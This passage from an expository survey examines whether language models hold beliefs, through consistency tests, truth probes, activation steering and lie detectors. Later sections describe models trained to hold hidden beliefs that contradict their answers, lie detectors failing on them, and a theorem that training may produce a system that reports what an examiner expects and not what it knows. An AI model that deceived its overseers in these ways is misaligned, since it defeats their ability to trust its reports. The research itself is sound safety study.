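Kassner and colleagues added software to their model, Macaw, without changing its weights. The software recorded every answer in a list called the BeliefBank. Each entry held a sentence, a verdict of true or false, and the model's confidence from 0 to 1, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The researchers also supplied 2,612 rules about animals and plants. Some were implications, such as that a dog has a tail, and others were exclusions, such as that nothing is both a dog and a bird.

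A program called a constraint solver then searched for the set of verdicts with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for overturning one of Macaw's answers rose with the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule was that rule's weight. For example, Macaw had answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, so one of those two answers had to be wrong. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, including the rule that trees are plants, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

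The software could also put the model's earlier answers in front of a question. Without them, Macaw answered that swallows have gills. When the question came after its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, Macaw answered that swallows don't have gills.

The researchers tested this on true and false claims about dozens of animals and plants. To measure consistency, they took the rules whose condition the system accepted and counted how often it also accepted the conclusion. A system that denied everything would never break such a rule, so they added weaker rules in the reverse direction (something with a tail is a dog, or a cat, and so on) to discourage the solver from denying everything. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that is high only if a system accepts most of the true claims and most of the claims it accepts are true. The scores after all the questions were as follows.

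| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The solver made the list both more consistent and more accurate, and combining it with relevant reminders raised accuracy slightly further, to 86.6. But random reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points without changing consistency.

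Enforcing consistency improved accuracy here because the rules were mostly true and Macaw accepted too many false claims. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true claims, but only about 54 per cent of the claims it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Applying the rules therefore mainly removed falsehoods. With false rules, the same solver would presumably have produced a list that was just as consistent but much less accurate.

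The solver sometimes introduced errors even when the rules were good. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked those facts to being a cat. Together, the weak rules outweighed a strong rule against it, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Macaw plainly didn't believe this. But the larger system stored it in plain English, in a list that could affect later answers, so a representationalist has some reason to say that the system believed it. A dispositionalist would want to know how the system later answered questions about rats.

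Betz and Richardson object in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that systems of this general kind are poor evidence about language models, because their designers build in the rationality. Macaw scored 72.5 for consistency by itself, and the rest of the system's consistency came from a solver and rules that people had written or checked.

### Vipers and their brains

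Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) applied a similar test in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to models with no solver or list to help them. The models had about 100 million weights each, which was small even then, and the results are now of historical interest. The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions or judge claims, then counted how often they gave the same answer to two wordings of a question.

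On one set of questions, the models' answers to different wordings agreed 69.5 per cent of the time. A typical pair was "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Agreement was only 25.8 per cent on another set, in which the models had to complete facts about people. Some of those facts have more than one right completion (a chemist may have won several awards, for example), so some of the disagreement may have been between two true answers.

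The models were more consistent when they were right. On the first set, they gave both wordings the same answer 91.8 per cent of the time when they had answered the original question correctly, and 61.4 per cent of the time when they hadn't. The overall rate was 69.5 per cent, so if they answered a fraction *a* of the original questions correctly, then 69.5 = 91.8*a* + 61.4(1 − *a*). This makes *a* about 0.27, which means they answered roughly 27 per cent of the questions correctly, well below the rate at which they were consistent.

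Hase and colleagues also tested implications, with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model got the claim about vertebrates right, it got the claim about brains right 85.6 per cent of the time. The contrapositive is that if a viper has no brain, it isn't a vertebrate, so a model that got the claim about brains wrong should also have rejected the claim about vertebrates. Models did so only 16.5 per cent of the time.

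The second result is much lower than the first mainly because the models rarely rejected the first claim. When they wrongly rejected it, they got the second claim right 58.3 per cent of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that they rejected about 6 per cent of the first claims. If a model's two answers were unrelated, it would have scored about 6 per cent on the contrapositive test, so 16.5 per cent is evidence of a weak connection. The 85.6 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, since a model could score well on implications by knowing both facts separately.

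Hase and colleagues then edited the models' weights to correct wrong answers one at a time. The edits made answers more consistent across wordings, raising agreement from 61.4 to 94.5 per cent on the first set of questions and from 24.7 to 84.6 per cent on the second. But on a set of 10,444 true or false claims, one edit in twenty also changed the answers to at least 390 other claims, and the researchers could see no reason why those claims should depend on each other. Someone who learns that a viper is a vertebrate should also conclude that it has a brain, but her unrelated beliefs should stay the same.

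They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, but they kept using the word "belief" because such qualities come in degrees.

### When any answer is right

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the implication test on a range of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They cited Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* to support testing belief by asking questions. They asked each model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. Three yeses counted as coherent, two yeses followed by a no counted as incoherent, and any other combination was not a valid test. Models could give accurate and coherent answers on this material, but there was no clear trend across models. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect coherence score, so the score means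 little without the accuracy figures that the paper also reports.

None of these experiments separates consistency from ability. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from "iron" to "cobalt", its answer may have changed because it had worked something out. A model that was better at chemistry would have answered correctly both times and looked more consistent. One way to avoid this problem is to ask questions with several right answers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. A model that continues with 8 and then explains the sequence by its growing gaps has contradicted itself, though either answer alone would be right.

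*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's models ambiguous sequences and asked separately for the next number and for the rule. The answers matched much more often in larger and more capable models. But capable models differ from weaker ones in more than size, so the comparison couldn't show why their answers matched more often.

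In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct to test whether a model's belief stays consistent as the conversation grows. They found that making a model larger did not by itself improve its consistency, but that further training on code and mathematics did. Consistency matters to anyone who reads a model's written working as a record of its reasoning, because the record is misleading if the belief behind it shifts for reasons other than the steps written down.

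The same training on code and mathematics also led to more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues call this seemingly contradictory, and take it to mean that consistent belief and superficial consistency need not go together. Schwitzgebel's conditions help explain this, since a model might keep to its original choice, as his stability condition requires, and still make mistakes about what follows from it. His account requires both stability and correct inference, so a model that improves at one and gets worse at the other has not clearly moved closer to believing anything.

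A model's answer also depends on the text already in its context window. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added different statements to the context before asking models for opinions. Statements that took the opposite side made the models' opinions least consistent, but statements on the same side and the model's own earlier answer also had an effect. If an experimenter asks forty wordings of a question in one conversation, the later answers depend partly on the earlier ones. She would need a new conversation for each wording to treat the answers as separate measurements.

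### What agreement reveals about truth

When a question has only one right answer, inconsistency puts an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an experimenter asks a model many yes-no questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and the two answers differ in a fraction *d* of the pairs. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. Even if both answers in every other pair are right, the model's accuracy over all its answers is therefore at most 1 − *d*/2.

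Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the two answers in a pair are independent, so an error on one doesn't make an error on the other more likely. The chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The answers agree 82 per cent of the time, so *d* is 0.18 and accuracy can be no higher than 91 per cent, which is close to the true figure of 90.

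A model that is right only 10 per cent of the time gives matching answers just as often. Both answers are right with probability 0.01 and both are wrong with probability 0.81, so they again agree 82 per cent of the time. In general, independent answers that are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*. An experimenter who sees only the rate of agreement therefore can't tell a very good model from a very bad one. Without assuming independence, she can conclude only that accuracy is between 9 and 91 per cent.

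Asking a yes-or-no question in more wordings narrows down how many of a model's answers are right, but doesn't settle it. If a model says yes to thirty wordings and no to ten, 75 per cent of its answers are right if the correct answer is yes, and 25 per cent if it is no. If it says yes to all forty, its answers are either all right or all wrong.

Agreement is better evidence of truth when there are many possible answers. Suppose a question has ten options and a model's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice only 10 per cent of the time, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time will do so 81 per cent of the time. But real models' errors aren't spread evenly. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is likely to name it again rather than switch to Perth, and Hase and colleagues' models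 repeated their answers on most of the questions they got wrong. Their 69.5 per cent agreement would allow accuracy of up to about 85 per cent if each question had one right answer, but their actual accuracy was nearer 27 per cent.

Engineers can also improve consistency directly. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, 2025) describes a method that uses a model's own confidence scores to steady its answers over successive turns of a conversation, and reports no loss of accuracy. That is good for users, but it means a new model can be more consistent without being right more often.

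### The ceiling on a noisy measure

Many experiments ask a model for a number instead of a yes or no, such as how probable it thinks each of 200 claims is. An experimenter can then calculate the correlation between these numbers and something else, such as the truth of the claims or the bets the model accepts. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step. If her questions are a noisy measure, the noise limits how high a correlation she can find.

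The derivation is short. Suppose each number *X* is the sum of a steady part *T*, which would be the same in any equivalent wording, and an error *E*, which is unrelated to *T* or to anything else. The reliability *r* of the measure is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. The experimenter can estimate it by asking every question in two wordings and correlating the two sets of answers, provided that the errors are independent and equally large in both. Now let *C* be whatever she wants to compare with *X*. The errors contribute nothing to the way *X* and *C* vary together, but they do add to the spread of *X*, and this gives:

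correlation of *X* with *C* = √*r* × correlation of *T* with *C*

Since no correlation exceeds 1, the correlation of *X* with *C* cannot exceed √*r*. If the two wordings correlate at 0.49, the model's stated probabilities can't correlate above 0.7 with the truth, its bets or anything else. Suppose the experimenter finds a correlation of 0.35 with the bets. If the bets contain no error, the steady part of the model's answers correlates with them at 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, so some of the apparent gap between what the model says and how it bets comes from the wording of her questions.

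A measure can be highly reliable without correlating highly with anything else, as in the example of the bathroom scale and the man's fitness. The ceiling also holds only if the errors are unrelated to *C*. If a model tends to say yes to everything, including bets, that tendency affects both sets of numbers and can push their correlation above the ceiling. Asking about the claims and offering the bets in one conversation could have the same effect.

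### Why repeats at temperature zero prove little

Asking a model exactly the same question repeatedly at a temperature of zero makes it look reliable, because at that setting the software always picks the most probable token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "no" has 0.49, the model will answer yes every time, just as it would if "yes" had 0.99. We therefore learn almost nothing from the repeated answers about how much more probable "yes" is than "no".

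A model may give different answers when the same question is repeated, even at temperature zero. Ward and colleagues used that setting and treated their models as deterministic, while acknowledging that this is not strictly true. They kept one answer to each question and drew many samples of questions, so the spread in their results reflects which questions they drew. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* gives a more direct reason for caution. Models that fairly consistently chose the same one of several correct answers still gave appreciable probability to the others.

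Temperature zero can also exaggerate disagreement. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 in one wording and 0.49 in another, the two answers will contradict each other even though the probabilities barely differ. Experimenters should report the probabilities if they can read them directly. Otherwise, they should vary the wording, start new conversations, and sample at a higher temperature.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

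In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models. If Nora says that there is beer in the fridge and also that there isn't, she breaks those norms, and her guests can tell her that she ought to make up her mind. A toaster that browns one slice and not the next is faulty, but the norms don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call the toaster "arational" and reserve "irrational" for something that is subject to the norms and breaks them.

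Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that models have internal representations, and ask what standard applies to those representations. Their argument rests on the nature of belief. Beliefs and imaginings both represent the world, but truth is the standard only for beliefs. If a woman falsely believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant, something is wrong with her belief even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen, but she could imagine the same thing without any fault.

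They think the standard for a base model is success in predicting text. By that standard, a false picture of the world would be better than a true one if it predicted the text better. They conclude that a base model's representations aren't beliefs. There is also no reason the representations should be coherent, since the model is meant to learn from internet text, which contains contradictions.

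Fine-tuning can change this. When people rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true, training selects internal states that help to produce true answers. Truth becomes part of what those states are for, so they can be beliefs. A norm of coherence follows, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge the objection that raters can reward false answers they believe are true. Raters may also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so truth is at most one of several aims, and it's unclear how much weight training must give to truth before the norm applies.

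To extend the argument to degrees of belief, they first define a model's degree of belief in *p*. They propose asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?", adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and dividing the sum by the probability of either assent or dissent. If a model would assent with probability 0.6, dissent with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The definition does not require a model's degrees of belief in *p* and in not-*p* to add up to 1, so a model can be incoherent.

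A theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998 explains what is wrong with incoherent degrees of belief. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.7 that there is beer in the fridge and 0.5 that there isn't, which add up to more than 1. One way to score inaccuracy is to count true as 1 and false as 0, then add up the squared distances from the truth. If there is beer, the model scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If there isn't, it scores 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. Anything that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, just as it has a reason to avoid contradictory answers, at least one of which must be wrong.

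The definition uses only one wording of the question. If a model assents at different rates to "Is it the case that eagles are birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", either its degree of belief depends on an arbitrary choice of wording, or it has a different degree of belief for each wording. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to what a model reveals in its answers, so the account doesn't cover models that can lie.

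Hofweber and colleagues see a further obstacle to testing whether models meet the norm. When a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational, or it may have faithfully learned contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a companion experiment that did this, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective, but it could equally be a sign that the model learned its text well, which is all they expect of a base model.

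Betz and Richardson trained models from scratch on consistent texts in a tiny artificial language for putting things in order, but the models still had inconsistent degrees of belief. They became more coherent only after further training on texts they had generated themselves. Betz and Richardson mention voting paradoxes as a possible cause of the inconsistency. Suppose one text puts three runners in the order Ann, Bob, Cat, another has Bob, Cat, Ann, and a third has Cat, Ann, Bob. Each text is consistent, but two of the three put Ann ahead of Bob, two put Bob ahead of Cat, and two put Cat ahead of Ann. A model that learned the majority view on each pair would have three beliefs that can't all be true. A model's inconsistency can therefore come from its training texts even when each text is consistent, if the texts contradict one another.

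Someone who doubts that training can give a machine an aim can still want it to be coherent, because a coherent model is easier to predict and rely on. She would treat a contradiction as a defect in a product rather than a failure of rationality. Combining a norm of consistency with dispositionalism also creates a difficulty. If consistency is part of what it takes to have a belief, a model that is inconsistent enough has no belief to criticise. The model that names cobalt in 60 conversations out of 100 may have no belief about the matter, and so may not be irrational, while the one that names Paris in 98 could be at fault in the other two.

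## Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model that names cobalt in 60 out of 100 conversations might store the right answer but fail to use it in the other 40. This would be hard to find out by asking more questions, but researchers can also look at the model's activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give two reasons for looking for beliefs inside a model. First, the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An experimenter can learn whether a person thinks it will probably rain tomorrow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Second, researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them, and restart the network from the same state.

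Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that tracking truth wouldn't help a system trained only to predict words. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, not to have true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. Representing whether a statement is true could likewise help a network predict text. They consider this a real possibility that researchers should investigate, but they don't claim that any network does it.

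### How to make a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier whose only input is the activations a model produces for a statement. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers interpret as the probability that the statement is true. To make a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually those for the last token, because a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The activations for "France" can therefore reflect the whole statement, while those for "Paris" can't. The researchers then train the classifier on some of the recorded activations, labelled "true" or "false", and test it on statements they held back.

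A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *s* into the probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Suppose a model had only two activations for each token, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 would have a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while one with −0.5 and 1 would have a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Real models have thousands of activations for each token, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe gives higher probabilities to statements that lie further along it. If those statements are mostly true, researchers call the direction a truth direction.

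Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as the probe instead of a linear classifier. Their dataset had about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed merely by learning facts about one subject, such as cities. The probes did well, so the activations contained something that correlated with truth across several subjects. Identifying it took further tests.

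### Training a probe without labels

Training a probe on labelled statements limits it to claims that people can already check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They take a question, such as whether penguins are birds, and answer it both ways to make a contrast pair. The probe gives a probability *p*⁺ to the "yes" version and *p*⁻ to the "no" version. Training then adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

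loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency condition is the part before the plus sign, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving everything a probability of 0.5. The part after the plus sign prevents this by penalising the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

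This second part also means that the probe's output isn't a degree of belief. Suppose a model were 60 per cent confident that penguins are birds. Probe outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 a loss of 0.0001. Training would therefore push the probe towards the extreme numbers however unsure the model was.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the statements are true. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the reverse, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true". With 100 pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to give 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other. All of them have zero loss, but only two match the truth, one of them in reverse. A probe that uses thousands of activations can produce a great many of these.

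A probe can easily reach zero by detecting the word "yes". Burns and colleagues guarded against this by first adjusting the activations so that the "yes" versions and the "no" versions had the same average. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be what the model knows.

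The method still worked well in many tests, with accuracy often above 80 per cent and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This difference suggests that a network can represent a claim as true even when the model answers that it is false.

### Penguins that cannot fly

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included hardly any negations. For example, the data contained "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". Levinstein and Herrmann therefore wrote negations of the statements about companies and scientific facts.

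Probes trained on the original statements mostly did worse than chance on the negations, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise familiar combinations of words. Such a probe would correctly reject "Penguins can fly" because penguins and flying rarely go together, and wrongly reject "Penguins cannot fly" for the same reason. Levinstein and Herrmann then added some negations to the training data, but accuracy on a set of common facts still fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negations.

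Contrast-consistent search failed in a different way, by finding something in the network that was highly consistent but had almost nothing to do with truth. The probes' loss was very low (0.002 to 0.004 for the linear ones), so they satisfied the consistency condition almost perfectly. But their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest possible score when the experimenter can choose which end of the direction means "true". Some of the difference from the original results may be because Levinstein and Herrmann used plain sentences and their negations, while most of the original tests used longer texts, such as film reviews.

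They argue that better data would only partly solve the problem. A probe might track whether most Westerners believe a claim, whether scientists accept it, or whether someone could easily verify it online. These properties differ from truth mainly where people dispute the truth, as with "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and researchers can't test a probe on disputed claims because they don't know the right labels. Checking for consistency doesn't rule these properties out either. If most people believe that penguins are birds, they don't also believe that penguins aren't birds. Statements that are true in a well-written novel are also consistent with one another.

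Later work overcame much of the difficulty with negations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews several such results. Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a line, and that this carries over from one set of statements to another. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that separates true from false in general and another that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could easily pick up a mixture of the two and then fail on negations. These results don't remove the worry about widely believed claims.

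### Four standards for a belief-like representation

The failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards for what researchers should look for: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model does so well. If a probe reads "false" from a capable model's activations about as often as "true" for claims like "Paris is in France", it isn't detecting what makes the model good at geography. The standard applies only to claims the model ought to get right. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume this about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein hope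 to detect a model's false beliefs too, once they have a method that works on true ones.

Someone who believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. If a probe reads "true" for one and "false" for the other, the representation fails on coherence. A representation also fails if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" but gives no sensible result for the two sentences joined with "and". Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't achieve it either.

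Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work on every subject. A direction that separates true from false comparisons of numbers but not true from false claims about cities would fail. Marks and Tegmark found a milder failure, in which statements that cities were in certain places had a different truth direction from statements that they weren't. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because it would let researchers apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. They call the requirement pragmatic. Oddly, it implies that a representation that seems scattered today might count as uniform once researchers have better tools for reading it, even though the model hasn't changed.

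To meet the standard of use, a representation has to affect what the model writes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, not a newspaper. A researcher finds the activations that supposedly represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and shifts them towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If it recommends the umbrella as strongly as before, the representation fails the standard, even if a probe can read it accurately. This standard is the hardest to test in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently.

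Accuracy and use roughly match Millière and Buckner's conditions for any representation, that it carries information and that the system uses it. Coherence and uniformity are additional requirements for belief. The list does not include stability over time, which Schwitzgebel requires for belief*. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should persist through a conversation, partly because researchers had hardly begun to measure this with probes.

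### Pushing on the activations

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. They trained linear probes on the main list of activations that each layer revises, and on the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. When the activations were pushed along the probes' directions, the models' behaviour reliably changed, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Probes trained on varied material found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Single attention heads gave the most encouraging results.

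Mendozza and Søgaard think these findings support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Their results are much better than those for LLaMA 30B, but coherence is still the weak point, and an incoherent representation is hard to describe as a belief on any account. The uniformity result also calls for caution, because training a probe on many subjects at once favours whatever those subjects have in common. The probe's success shows that a common direction exists, but not that the model relies on it for every subject.

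In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens inside a model when two answers compete. They were testing one of a list of possible indicators of consciousness, namely that a system forms beliefs, acts on them and monitors them. They asked Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) questions the models could already answer correctly, and added a false claim to the prompt. For example, they might claim that an encyclopaedia gives New York as the capital of France, and then ask for the capital. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

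To measure how strongly each answer figured in the reasoning, the researchers copied activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where they replaced the activations for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that point scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They averaged each answer's scores over many points and layers and called the result its belief dominance. The table shows the median of the right answer's belief dominance minus the wrong answer's, so a negative number means the wrong answer was dominant.

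| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

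Stating the wrong answer as fact had a far larger effect than mentioning it neutrally, so the measure doesn't just record which words are in the prompt. Attributing the claim to a reliable source also had more effect than attributing it to Reddit, as it would for a sensible believer. Given the same claims, Llama's activations still favoured the right answer in every row, while Gemma's favoured the wrong one whenever the prompt asserted it.

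Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether dominance affects the final answer. They took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, and added them at regular intervals while it reasoned. This moved the model towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer being promoted, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted any rise in that answer's score relative to the other's as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that these activations influence the decision, but it doesn't show that adding them usually reverses it.

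It is less clear that the activations are beliefs. The measure detects a concept, such as New York, whereas the content of a belief is a whole claim, such as that New York is the capital of France. A model also processes the concept of New York when it writes "the user says New York, but this is wrong". Averaging over the whole text reduces this problem, though it may not remove it. A more serious problem is that the instruction to trust the user, in the last row of the table, favoured the wrong answer more than any other prompt. A person can agree to treat a friend's word as final during a game without changing her mind about the capital of France. Dominance may therefore reflect the answer that the model is preparing to give, whether or not the model believes it.

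The researchers also examined whether models can monitor these states. They gave each model 30 example prompts, labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without explaining the labels. The models then had to label new prompts. On factual questions they were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. When the researchers added activations for the wrong answer while leaving the text unchanged, Gemma gave that answer the highest label on 47 per cent of prompts, up from 17 per cent, so its labels depended partly on its internal state. Llama's labels were barely more accurate than chance on a second task, which involved working out what a pronoun referred to.

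### Belief, acceptance and playing a part

Friedman and Duede argue that findings of this kind can't establish belief unless researchers anchor them in behaviour. One of their reasons draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, while privately doubting it.

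The lawyer's acceptance would meet all four standards fairly well. It guides what she says, it has to fit with the rest of her case, it can extend to any subject that comes up in court, and it may well be true. Someone who used a probe to read it from her brain might easily mistake it for a belief. Telling the two apart would require watching her in different circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with what is at stake. For example, if she would let her client look after her children, she probably does believe that he is innocent.

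Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs. If different situations bring out different beliefs, a probe trained on statements presented in one way will find at most one fragment. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which alter the electric fields they produce to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists had studied this response with signals that covered a fish's whole body. They realised only after watching fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would have missed without observing the fish's behaviour first.

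Role-play can test whether a probe still works when the context changes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. On an easier test, where only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can do well just by detecting the character. The failures show that these probes had not isolated truth from the things that usually accompany it, but not what the model believes while it plays the part.

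To test a lie detector properly, researchers need some other way to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, verified these beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When 31 publicly available models lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, all four detectors tested did better on more capable models. But on the 13 specially trained models, every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing would score 0.5). However, the judge had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

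Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. His method also illustrates Friedman and Duede's point, since he needed evidence from the models' writing and their performance on other tasks before he could say whether a probe was right. But this doesn't show that behaviour is enough by itself. The models' final answers were the opposite of what they apparently believed, so anyone who had only those answers could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute to the answer, but deny that they are the largest part of it.

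### Honest answers and answers that please an examiner

Suppose engineers train a model to classify computer programs as correct or incorrect, and reward it for agreeing with an expert who is always right during training. Two very different systems would do equally well. One gives its own best guess about the program, and the other predicts what the expert would say. Their answers differ only when a program has a bug too subtle for the expert to find. The second system would call that program correct even if it had found the bug.

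Friedl, Ward and colleagues turn this example into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). "Latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. The researchers call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the system's beliefs, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. The researchers prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in suitable environments for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding true answers should encourage honesty. But people can reward true answers only where they can tell which answers are true.

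The theorem concerns training that depends only on what a system does and doesn't favor any one of the systems that would perform perfectly in training. If the expert would make mistakes in some situation outside training, such a procedure may produce the system that predicts the expert instead of the honest one, even if every reward during training was correct. If the expert also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, every sufficiently capable system will be one that predicts the expert.

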